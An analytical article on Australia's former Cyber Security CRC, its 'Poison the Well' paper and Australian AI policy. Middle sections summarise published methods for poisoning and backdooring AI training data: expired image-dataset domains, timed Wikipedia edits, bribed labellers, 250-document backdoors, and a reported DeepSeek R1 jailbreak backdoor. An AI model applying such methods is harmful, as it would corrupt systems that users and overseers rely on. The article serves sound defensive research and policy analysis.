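# Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre on AI security and AI regulation

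## The Centre and the consultations it could answer

The Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre (CSCRC, or the Centre) was a not-for-profit company in which Australian businesses, universities and government agencies did joint research on cyber security. It began in 2018 with seven years of federal funding and closed in early 2025. Besides funding research, the Centre advised governments on policy, including on artificial intelligence (AI). Its fullest public statement on AI was a November 2023 paper, "Poison the Well", about the data AI systems learn from.

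Cyber security specialists usually describe their aims as confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records breaches their confidentiality. An intruder who changes the blood types in those records damages their integrity, which requires data to be accurate and free of tampering. A criminal who locks the hospital out of its records until it pays a ransom attacks their availability.

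Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. People often have to tag or rate the examples before a model can use them, for instance by marking an email as spam or one answer as better than another. This is called data labelling. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the open web, and its developers then usually refine it with examples that people have written or rated. Anyone who can change the examples can change what the model learns, so training data raises concerns about integrity as well as the more familiar ones about privacy.

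### Money, members and people

Australia's federal government has run the Cooperative Research Centres (CRC) Program since 1990. According to Cooperative Research Australia's *About the CRC Program*, the program supports industry-led collaborations between businesses, researchers and the people who will use the research, for up to ten years. The government makes a grant for a fixed term, and the participants add cash and in-kind contributions such as staff time. CSCRC's 2019 slides, *The Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre*, put the average federal contribution to a CRC at $3.6 million a year (all sums are in Australian dollars). The Centre's own grant of $50 million over seven years was about twice that per year.

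The participants promised more than the Commonwealth did. iTnews' *Govt, industry invest $140m for cybersecurity CRC* put their share at $89.8 million in cash and in kind. It credited the money to industry, but Government News attributed it to 25 industry, research and government partners. iTnews' *Govt picks WA to host cyber research centre HQ* included $5.6 million from the state of Western Australia, where the Centre had its headquarters at Edith Cowan University in Perth. The public share of the total was therefore larger than the federal grant, which was a little over a third.

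The Centre's membership changed over the years. AARNet's *Government funds cyber security cooperative research centre* (2017) named the telecommunications company Optus, the Australian Taxation Office and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC among the founders, but none of them is among the 23 participants in CSCRC's later *Who We Are*. That list has six universities and Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. The government participants are the Department of Home Affairs, the Australian Federal Police, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the governments of New South Wales and Western Australia. Most of the rest are companies, including the network equipment maker Cisco, National Australia Bank, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, two energy businesses (ActewAGL and Jemena) and small security firms such as Penten.

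Much of what these members paid for was practical. CSCRC's *Other Projects* describes a tool that ranks suspicious emails for overworked analysts, which the Western Australian government had put into its security operations centre, and a series of exercises in which more than 60 professionals defended a simulated piece of critical infrastructure. The project closest to AI security was Socrates, which ran from November 2022 to November 2024 and dealt with whether an organisation can trust the software it brings in. Its researchers built a prototype called AI-Compass for testing the security and privacy of machine-learning models, and gave it to members to evaluate. As part of the same project, a law and policy group made nine policy submissions and gave oral evidence to a parliamentary committee for one of them.

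Rachael Falk, a lawyer with a background in telecommunications, was chief executive for more than six years. Anne-Louise Brown was director of policy. Australian Cyber Conference's *Anne-Louise Brown* (2024) credits her as co-author of several of the Centre's policy papers, on AI, ransomware, cyber insurance and internet-connected devices.

### The claim to independence

One of the Centre's stated goals was to "be an independent voice for cyber security". On its home page, it also promised "frank and fearless" research, the phrase Australians use for the advice public servants owe their ministers.

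The board gives the claim some support. CSCRC named ten directors and described six as independent, including the chair, former senator Kate Lundy, so no single member could outvote the others. But the other four seats went to Edith Cowan University, Cisco, Data61 and Abigail Bradshaw, the director-general of the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects foreign signals intelligence and is the government's main technical authority on cyber security. Bradshaw took over the agency in September 2024, so the list shows the board as it stood in the Centre's last months. The Centre had ties to the intelligence world from the beginning. CSIRO credits David Irvine, who had run both the domestic security service and the foreign intelligence service, with leadership in founding it.

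The government was also a customer of the Centre. Stoago's *What does Cyber Security Research Centre Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, a page compiled from procurement and company records, lists four federal contracts between 2018 and 2023, worth a total of $2.1 million. Agencies awarded all four by limited tender, in which they approach chosen suppliers without open competition. Home Affairs, itself a member of the Centre, bought $371,000 of research services. These sums are small compared with the grant and seem very unlikely to have influenced anyone's opinion.

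Falk's appointments matter more. The minister for home affairs and cyber security put Falk on a three-person expert board to advise on the national cyber security strategy for 2023 to 2030. When the government released the strategy, the Centre praised it in a press release, *National Cyber Strategy a ‘Game Changer’ for Australia* (2023), which disclosed Falk's role. Lundy also announced in the release that the Centre was working with government on options for its future after the grant ran out. An organisation in that position can still criticise a minister, but it has reasons to be selective about when it does.

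There is also evidence on the other side. According to CSCRC's *Rachael Falk* (2023), Falk led the independent review of how Home Affairs had managed the 2022 data breaches at Optus and the health insurer Medibank. The review therefore examined Home Affairs, a member of the Centre, over an incident at a founding member. This could count for or against independence, because the government trusted Falk to judge a department but also chose someone the department already knew well.

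None of this shows that a member dictated what the Centre wrote, but it does affect how much weight its different statements deserve. The Centre's calls for new legal duties on businesses are more credible because a bank or an energy company among its members might have to bear the costs, though this reasoning is weaker for members that sell security products. The Centre also shared a boardroom with the agency that watches foreign states, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation of the Centre's warnings about those states.

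### When the Centre closed

In the November 2023 press release, Lundy said that the Centre's funding would end at the close of 2024 and that it might become an "independent cyber security research, law and policy institute". The funding ended roughly on schedule, and all the projects the Centre listed as live had end dates in November or December 2024. In January 2025 the Centre published *Cyber Security Roadmap and Guidance for Cooperative Research Centres* (CSCRC, 2025), which advises similar bodies on protecting their own data. In the foreword, Falk described sitting among boxes and packing tape with the laptops already wiped. By 10 February Falk had become a partner at the law firm Ashurst, according to *Ashurst grows risk advisory with 2 new partners* (Croft, 2025).

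The Centre's business number lapsed on 31 March 2025, according to *Current details for ABN 11 605 454 144* on ABN Lookup, the government's public record of business numbers. Stoago, citing the companies register, says the company was deregistered, and so ceased to exist in law, on 2 July 2025. The Centre is not on the government's list of *Current Cooperative Research Centres (CRCs)*. Its website stayed online and still described the Centre in the present tense, so a visitor could easily take it for a working organisation.

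There is no sign that the institute Lundy spoke of ever opened. The nearest thing to a continuation is a postgraduate scholarship in Irvine's memory, offered by the science agency CSIRO. *David Irvine Scholarship*, published by CSIRO, limits it to students at the Centre's six member universities and says it is meant to "honour and extend" the old partnership. The scholarship supports the training of researchers and has no policy advisory role.

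The Centre effectively stopped work in January 2025. It operated during all three federal consultations on AI held between 2020 and 2024. It was no longer operating when the government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, so any account of what it would have thought of the plan is guesswork.

### How a consultation works

An Australian department considering a new policy commonly publishes a discussion paper with a list of questions and a closing date. Any person or organisation may reply with a submission, usually a letter or short report that answers some of the questions and argues for a position. The department publishes most submissions, except where the sender asks for confidentiality, and officials summarise the responses and advise their minister. Parliamentary committees collect submissions for their own inquiries in much the same way and can also call witnesses. Neither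 process obliges the government to adopt a suggestion or explain why it rejected one. A submission is therefore good evidence of what an organisation wanted but not of its influence, even if the final policy matches.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department, which had a slightly longer name in 2020) ran all three AI consultations. Over those four years, it asked first how to get more AI, then how to make AI safe, and then what a law should contain.

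In late 2020 the department called for views on an AI Action Plan, with an emphasis on the economy. Officials asked how government could help businesses develop and adopt AI, how Australia could train and attract specialists, and how AI might help with national problems. They also asked about responsible use, but in that area Australia relied on voluntary ethics principles from 2019, one of which covered privacy and data security. The government published the plan in June 2021.

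ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and on 1 June 2023 the department opened a different kind of consultation with the paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, whose 20 questions dealt mainly with regulation. The department asked which risks existing law failed to cover, whether Australia should ban any uses of AI outright, and whether obligations should grow with the level of risk. It attached a draft risk-based scheme in which measures such as impact assessments, notices to users and human oversight became stricter for more dangerous uses.

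The government received more than 500 submissions. In its interim response of January 2024, it accepted that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI in high-risk settings. It promised to consider mandatory rules for those settings, while leaving most low-risk uses largely alone. It also promised a voluntary safety standard and a group of expert advisers. It left open how to define "high-risk", what the rules would require and what kind of law would contain them.

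### The ten guardrails

The department put forward answers on 5 September 2024, in a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails were ten duties, which the department proposed to divide between the developers who build AI systems and the deployers who put them to use. In slightly simplified form, an organisation would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering who is responsible, what skills the organisation has and how it will comply;
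2. run a risk management process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect its AI systems, and manage the quality and provenance of data (that is, where the data came from);
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use;
5. make sure that people can control a system or intervene in it;
6. tell users when AI is making decisions, when they are dealing with an AI and when content is AI-generated;
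7. give people whom a system affects a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks to certify that the organisation has met the other duties.

Data security falls mainly under the third duty. The eighth also matters, because a hospital or bank that buys a finished model generally cannot inspect the data behind it and depends on what the developer discloses. On the same day, the government released its voluntary standard, which had nine of the same ten items. The standard included a commitment to engage with the people a system affects instead of conformity assessment.

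The department proposed to treat AI as high-risk on either of two grounds. The first was a system's intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would weigh the possible harm to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law, and consider how severe and widespread that harm could be. The department preferred these principles to a fixed list of uses, but asked whether respondents would rather have a list. The second ground was the nature of the model. General-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many tasks, would come under the rules because nobody can foresee all their applications.

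The guardrails could take three legal forms. Parliament could write them into existing laws one field at a time, which would cause the least upheaval but could leave gaps and inconsistencies between fields such as medical devices and consumer credit. It could pass a framework law with common definitions and duties, and amend other statutes so that existing regulators enforced them, although those regulators' powers would still be limited by their own statutes. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy, probably with a dedicated regulator, but this might duplicate rules that businesses already followed. The department took submissions on the choice until 4 October 2024, when the Centre's last research projects had eight to twelve weeks left.

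## How training data can be corrupted

In *Poison the Well*, Falk and Brown argued that public discussion of AI and cyber security had paid too little attention to whether someone could tamper with the data from which AI systems learn. Commentators had written much more about deepfakes, tailored phishing emails, disinformation and attacks on driverless cars. Falk and Brown focused on large language models because governments, companies and the public were adopting them so quickly. They argued that if an attacker corrupted the data behind a model that a government used, citizens could receive false or biased answers, and the loss of trust could hold back useful systems as well. Their four recommendations are based on two threats, data poisoning in general and tampering by the people who label the data.

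Researchers had already studied the subject widely. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the study on which the Centre relied most, pointed to hundreds of earlier papers on what poisoning can do and how to defend against it. But the claim of neglect has held up as a criticism of policy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) still found that governments and industry pay too little attention to the integrity of AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies protect availability without prompting because outages cost them revenue. The think tank RAND has published a framework for preventing the theft of models, but they knew of no equivalent for integrity.

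### Four kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker puts malicious, biased or incorrect examples into the training data so that the model learns false patterns. The Centre lists four types of data poisoning, taken from a 2023 draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A spam filter can illustrate all four.

Availability poisoning ruins the whole model, so that the filter misjudges most emails and its owner has to switch it off. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause a mistake on one or a few chosen inputs, such as a particular email that the filter should have blocked. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a hidden signal, known as a trigger, so that any email containing a certain odd phrase gets through. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the trained model directly instead of the training examples, so this type has little to do with the rest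 of the Centre's paper, which is about data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's later edition, keeps the same four headings.

The types differ in how easily a developer can notice them. A filter that fails on most emails is easy to notice, but a backdoored one behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Falk and Brown worried mostly about models that would spread bias and misinformation. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because ordinary testing can detect it fairly easily. They worry more about backdoors, which they describe as already technically feasible.

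### Web pages that change and snapshots that do not

Carlini and colleagues, who worked at Google, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and the security company Robust Intelligence, asked whether an outsider with little money could get bad data into the datasets that developers actually use, a practical question that most earlier researchers had skipped. They described two ways to do it.

The first affects large collections of captioned images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer then downloads the pictures. The picture at an address may no longer be the one the maintainers saw. Some of the domain names have since expired, and whoever buys one can put something else at the listed addresses.

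The Centre's figures of US$60 and 0.01% come from this part of the study. Carlini and colleagues calculated that US$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That share is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M, which has about 408 million entries, and roughly 75,000 in COYO-700M, which has 747 million.

The second way is to corrupt text by making false edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia rather than on the live site. A false edit that is present when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy even after a volunteer corrects the article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they expected blocked accounts and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that.

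The researchers did not carry out either method, although Falk and Brown described them as having filled websites with images that ended up in datasets and added sentences to Wikipedia. They did buy some lapsed domains, but only to count how often people tried to download the listed pictures, and their server answered every request with an error message. They made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought it would be unethical. To measure the effect of poisoned pictures, they swapped images in their own copy of a dataset. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the first method in a real attack, and found none. The study therefore supports the Centre's point that poisoning can be cheap, but it shows only that such an attack was possible.

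Some of the weaknesses have since been fixed. Six of the image datasets now include a digital fingerprint for each picture, so developers can reject any picture that has changed. But this check also rejects the many pictures that have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. When Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures in 2023, they could still download 2.9 million, and only 1.1 million of those matched exactly. Developers cannot use this check on a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare against.

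### From 0.01% to 250 documents

Falk and Brown also used the 0.01% figure as the share of training data that an attacker needs to poison. The US$60 calculation estimates how much of the data an attacker could control. The evidence that poisoning such a small share is enough comes from an earlier experiment by Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They altered 300 of 3 million captioned images (0.01%), and the resulting model misidentified pictures carrying a small patch about half the time. To make a model misidentify one chosen picture, they needed only three altered examples, which worked in about 40% of attempts.

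Even for one type of model, the amount of corrupted data needed depended on what the attacker wanted. These models matched pictures to captions, so the finding was only indirect evidence about the language models the Centre was writing about.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes a far better test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models generally received more text, as they would in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce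 gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success was measured by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 counted as noticeable damage, and the increases found were above 200.

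For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The Centre's 0.01% would have been about 15,000 documents of the same length. More importantly, the result means that a percentage is the wrong way to measure the danger, because as training sets grow, an attacker has more places to plant documents but does not need to plant more of them.

This makes the Centre's warning about text from the web much stronger than it was in 2023 and gives the Wikipedia estimate more weight. Souly and colleagues note that edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models. That is far more than it took to corrupt their own models.

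These results have important limits. The trigger in the main experiment produced only gibberish, which would annoy users but not covertly influence them. In a smaller experiment, the researchers made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release, and they describe earlier findings on that as inconclusive. They also did not try to slant a model's answers in general, which is closer to what the Centre feared.

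At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by leaving malicious text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. The backdoor let users get around the model's safety restrictions. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so independent confirmation would be better. If the account is right, one person working alone has already used the open web to do to a major model roughly what the Centre warned about.

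### Whether developers can secure a model

Falk and Brown also wrote that research indicated it was impossible to secure language models against poisoning "without significant sacrifices in performance". They concluded that protection could be expensive enough to affect a product's commercial viability.

The quotation comes from Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *LLM Censorship*, examines whether a filter can reliably stop a model from producing forbidden text. It mentions poisoning only in one sentence about related work, which credits the point to El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*.

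El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument rather than a test on language models. Training involves a lot of averaging, because each person's data shifts the model's parameters in some direction and the developer combines the shifts. Suppose *N* people contribute, *f* of them are malicious, nobody knows which, and each contribution can lie up to a distance Δ from a central point.

Suppose *N* − *f* contributions sit at one extreme and the other *f* at the opposite extreme. If the small group are the liars, the correct average is the majority's value. But if they are honest people with unusual data, and *f* members of the majority are lying, the correct average is some way towards the minority. These two answers are 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*) apart, and the developer cannot tell which is right, so any average the developer chooses could be wrong by at least *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*).

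The possible error grows with Δ, so it is larger when honest contributors differ widely, as people who write on the internet do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that an honest majority would be enough to protect the model if everyone's data were alike and plentiful. They add that large models seem to perform best when they memorise their training data, and that making them smaller for security would reduce their accuracy.

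The calculation for averages is sound, but the step from averages to chatbots is less certain. It rests only on the argument that securing a large model is very unlikely to be easier than securing an average. The minimum error also shrinks with the share of malicious contributors. If one person in a thousand is malicious, it is about a thousandth of Δ, and only an experiment could show whether an error of that size does any visible harm. "Research indicates" was too strong a phrase for this evidence. The more modest claim that protection has drawbacks is easier to believe. For example, the fingerprint check on images blocks swapped pictures completely, but a developer who had applied it to the 2018 dataset would have kept only a third of the pictures.

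### The people who label the data

The paper's most original argument is about the workers who label training data. AI companies send much of this work to poorer countries, and Falk and Brown collected press reports on the conditions there. *Time* magazine had reported that workers in Kenya earned about US$2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm. The firm received tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. OpenAI wanted the labels to build a system that would detect such material and remove it from ChatGPT. In the Philippines, an estimated two million people did this kind of online piecework, and some complained of exploitation. In Venezuela, many people took it up as the economy collapsed.

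Falk and Brown argued that these conditions, which other writers had treated as an ethical problem, were also a security problem, because someone could get data mislabelled by bribing or coercing poor workers or corrupt officials. A worker might, for instance, label a description of child abuse as something harmless, like a tree or a cat. Falk and Brown suspected that foreign states might be interested in such attacks. They acknowledged that there was no evidence of any, but called attacks on training data "seemingly inevitable".

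Falk and Brown cite reports that are good evidence of hardship among labellers, but they give no example of a labeller taking money to falsify data. Low pay plausibly makes a bribe cheaper, but a well-paid engineer with access to the whole dataset could do more damage than a labeller who sees a small part of it. Developers can also have several people label the same passage, so an attacker would have to corrupt more of them.

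The Kenyan example involves a narrower danger than the one the Centre described. Those labels were for a filter, so false ones would have let more abusive text through rather than changed what ChatGPT itself had learned. A serious attacker would mark the passage as acceptable rather than give it a label like "cat", which any spot check would catch.

The 0.01% figure does not carry over to bribed labellers, though Falk and Brown used it again to show that a few bribes might be enough. In the web-scale study, the attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, whereas a bribed labeller can change the label but not the text being labelled. The same percentage also gives very different totals, 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M but only ten examples in a labelled set of 100,000.

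Researchers have since tested false labels more directly, mostly in the stage of training where people choose the better of two answers from a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated malicious labellers and found that about 5% of the labels generally had to be wrong for a backdoor to reach the finished model, which is 500 times the Centre's figure.

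An attacker may not need even that 5%. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues showed in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) that an attacker who chooses carefully can often get the same effect with fewer false labels than earlier methods used. They say the most realistic attacker at this stage is arguably a labeller who can change only the labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers deliberately reversed some of the human judgements, and the more they reversed, the more harmful the models became. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes other experiments in which small amounts of corrupted feedback made models less helpful and less truthful.

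Contractors also write examples for models to imitate, and an attacker may need to poison very few of them. When Souly and colleagues refined two existing models with partly poisoned data, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data for one of the models from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. In this experiment, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, which is much more serious than making it produce gibberish.

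There is now reasonable evidence that false labels and planted examples can corrupt a language model, even though the Centre's number was wrong. But in all these experiments, the researchers altered the data themselves. None tested whether an outsider could recruit enough labellers, or whether a company's checks would catch them. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, but say the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied".

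## The rules the Centre asked for and what Australia did

"Poison the Well" is the best evidence of what the Centre wanted from AI policy, because little else is available. The Centre's website lists a submission on the AI Action Plan dated 27 November 2020, but there appears to be no public copy. The list stops in March 2022, so it does not show whether the Centre replied to the 2023 and 2024 consultations.

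In 2024, a Senate committee also held an inquiry into adopting AI. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists 245 submissions, ten of them anonymous or confidential, and the Centre is not among the named submitters. Several of the Centre's members made their own submissions, including Home Affairs, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian Federal Police and CSIRO.

University researchers with Centre funding may have said more, but CSCRC gives no titles for the Socrates project's nine policy submissions. Scholars at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where the Centre paid for a laboratory on the security of energy systems, responded to the 2023 consultation in UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023). They wrote as individual researchers and did not mention the Centre, so their views cannot be taken as the Centre's. Their submission is still useful for comparison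 because they addressed many of the same questions and often reached different conclusions.

### Records of training data

The first recommendation was that Australia introduce "oversight, transparency and governance measures" for training data. Falk and Brown noted that most companies building large language models published little about their datasets. They pointed to a suggestion by researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that developers provide datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe finished models. According to UNSW Allens Hub, a model card usually gives the model's name and version, its type, its inputs and outputs, the data behind it, test results, and known limitations and biases. The UNSW researchers wanted government agencies to require a model card whenever they bought generative AI.

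A hospital could learn from such a document that a model's text came from a general crawl of the web, or that a contractor had labelled it, and could then ask what checks the developer had made. But it would not reveal an attack. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and a developer who had unknowingly collected them could still write an accurate datasheet. To help with integrity, the datasheet would have to cover who could have changed the data between collection and training, and how the developer would have noticed a change.

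Detailed disclosure could also help an attacker. The cheap attack on image datasets depends on published lists of web addresses. Falk and Brown quoted the researchers on this point but did not discuss how it conflicts with their own call for transparency. One solution would be to publish a summary for buyers and let only an auditor or regulator see the full record.

They used Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a legal model. It required developers of high-risk systems to manage their data properly and to use datasets that were relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete". Falk and Brown called this a "pragmatic first step", though they expected amendments. Taken literally, the draft standard was impossible to meet, since nobody can remove every error from billions of web pages. The final text, adopted in 2024, requires data that is "sufficiently representative"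 and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Developers must also consider where their data came from and manage how it is labelled.

Article 10 is mostly about quality and bias. Article 15 of the Act covers deliberate attacks and explicitly calls for measures against data poisoning, as it did in the draft. The Centre's paper does not mention Article 15, although that article was closer to the paper's argument. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general chatbot is not automatically one of these. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training data.

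The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Australia has therefore had little chance to learn from how Article 10 works in practice.

The third duty in the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) fit the Centre's request better. It covered security and data provenance, including for general-purpose models, but it never became binding.

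As an interim measure until stronger rules were ready, the Centre suggested voluntary promises like those of several American AI companies, which had agreed to security testing before release and to independent checks for weaknesses. Australia's voluntary standard of September 2024 was broadly similar. UNSW Allens Hub had warned against leaving such codes to industry, because companies take a long time to write them and know much more than the regulator. It preferred mandatory codes that government and industry would design together. Its objection is especially strong for poisoning, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether a developer has kept a promise to check its data.

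### Foreign rules and the critical infrastructure law

The second recommendation was to bring Australian rules into line with those of other countries. This makes practical sense because Australia imports most of its AI, and foreign developers are more likely to meet requirements they already face elsewhere. Falk and Brown particularly emphasised common technical standards.

The Centre was less clear about whose approach to follow. It proposed treating the EU Act as a "test case" but also thought the British approach could work well in Australia. The EU wrote one law for AI across the economy, whereas Britain planned to have existing regulators apply shared principles in their own fields. Australia could borrow definitions and standards from both but would still have to choose between the two structures.

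UNSW Allens Hub openly preferred the approach of a Swiss position paper, which rejected a general AI law in favour of adapting existing laws. The Hub's researchers argued that few of the harms people associate with AI are unique to it. Their main example was Robodebt, a government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Robodebt used ordinary programmed rules, so a law limited to machine learning would not have covered it. The researchers wanted to reform privacy, consumer, discrimination and administrative law instead.

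Data poisoning is a partial exception. It happens to systems that learn from examples, so a rule against it can reasonably be specific to that technology. The UNSW researchers identified official decision-making as an area where a poisoned model could do particular harm. They listed 18 federal laws and regulations that let computer programs make official decisions. Some require certification that a system is "functioning correctly", wording the researchers thought was badly suited to AI, which will always make some mistakes. A model with a backdoor would be even harder to certify, because it could pass every ordinary test.

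The Centre suggested starting with the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which puts security duties on operators of essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals. It knew this law well, having made four submissions on reforming it between September 2020 and February 2022, beginning with *Protecting Critical Infrastructure and Systems of National Significance* (2020). Falk and Brown gave no details of how the law could apply to AI, but one way might be through its risk management rules, which require many operators to keep a written program for dealing with cyber, personnel, supply chain and physical hazards. An electricity company that used AI to forecast demand could treat a corrupted model as a supply chain hazard and require the model's supplier to show how it had protected the training data.

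This would have been quicker than passing a new law, and the businesses involved already report to a regulator. It would also have started where a wrong answer could do serious damage. But these duties fall on the companies that use AI, and most of them have little power over a large foreign developer. The law would also miss many of the uses that worried the Centre, such as a chatbot that answers questions about welfare payments.

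Later changes to the law did not focus on AI. In November 2024 Parliament extended the law to some systems that store important business data, which might include training data that an operator keeps itself. Neither this change nor the 2023 risk management rules created a specific duty for AI training data. While Parliament was considering the amendments, the policy group Good Ancestors asked the government, in *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, to use its existing risk management powers against national security risks from AI. It also wanted the official explanation of the bill to mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. A general duty to manage hazards can cover a poisoned model, but the rules contain little to help an operator recognise the danger.

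### Modern slavery statements as a security check

The third recommendation followed from the Centre's concern about data labellers. Under the Modern Slavery Act 2018, organisations operating in Australia must publish a statement each year if their revenue, including that of the businesses they control, is at least $100 million. The statement describes the risk of modern slavery in the organisation's operations and supply chains and what the organisation is doing about it.

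Falk and Brown proposed using these statements to follow AI supply chains. A large company that used AI might have to name the other firms involved in making and supplying it. A company that built its own models could describe its training data and where it came from. If a bank bought a customer service model, for example, its statement might name the developer and the contractor that had labelled the data. This would make the supply chain more open, since at present a customer may not know that such a contractor exists.

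However, it would be a weak security check. Workers with good conditions could still be bribed, and a list of suppliers does not show whether several people labelled each example, whether anyone looked for suspicious patterns, or who could change the labels afterwards. Companies also report after the year has ended, when a poisoned model could already have been in use for months.

The Act also covers less than the Centre's theory required. Falk and Brown acknowledged that it was meant for serious exploitation, such as forced labour, and not for low pay or poor conditions, but most of their evidence was about low pay and distressing work. A company could truthfully report that it had found no modern slavery among its labellers and still depend on workers who earned US$2 an hour.

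The revenue threshold also has little to do with the danger from a bad model. A supermarket chain that used AI to write advertisements would have to report, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue that sold diagnostic software to hospitals would not. Some suppliers below the threshold would appear in their larger customers' statements. Even so, a security rule would more sensibly depend on what the system does.

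The 2018 Act set no penalty for failing to publish a statement. An official review in May 2023, six months before the Centre's paper, recommended adding penalties and lowering the threshold to $50 million. The changes would apply the Act to more companies and make it harder to ignore, but they would not require statements to address data integrity. The Centre's proposal could help identify who labels the data, but someone else would still have to check the labels.

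### Research funding and AUKUS

The last recommendation was to fund more research into AI-related cyber threats and make Australia a leader in the field. Falk and Brown called the protection of very large datasets a "wicked problem", one with no neat solution. They wanted technical work on it, as well as research on the people in the system and on alternatives to risky and unethical labelling. The Centre funded such research and so stood to benefit from this advice, but later experiments have shown that the basic questions were open in 2023.

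They suggested working with allies under Pillar Two of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar Two covers advanced military technology, including AI and cyber. The three governments already share secrets, which would help them compare real attacks. But most of the data at issue belongs to private companies or is on the open web, and the developers who need better defences work in many countries, so secret results would not help most of them. Souly and colleagues published their findings openly, which seems a better model for this problem than a defence program.

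Other organisations have also asked for research money. In August 2025 the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) recommended more research across the economy, with a strong emphasis on cyber security for new technologies in critical infrastructure. Three months later, ATSE's *Strategic advice* put Australia's investment in AI over the previous five years at just over $300 million. The academy represents people who do this kind of work, so it too has an interest in more research funding.

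### From mandatory guardrails to a proposed regulator

For a time, Australia seemed likely to pass a broad AI law. In its *Final report* (2024), the Senate committee recommended new legislation for high-risk AI across the economy, the most ambitious of the industry department's three options. It also wanted large language models on an explicit list of high-risk uses, which would have dealt with one of the main gaps in Article 10.

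The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended in an interim report in August 2025 that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The Commission thought that rules specific to AI should be a last resort. Its approach was close to that of the UNSW researchers, but they wanted extensive reform of the existing laws, while the Commission was chiefly worried that regulation would hold back investment and productivity.

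The National AI Plan of December 2025 took a similar approach. The government dropped the ten mandatory guardrails and said it would rely on existing laws and regulators. It also announced $29.9 million for an Australian AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced systems and advise the regulators. The institute would have no power of its own to make a developer change a model. Its tests could help with some kinds of poisoning but might well miss a backdoor.

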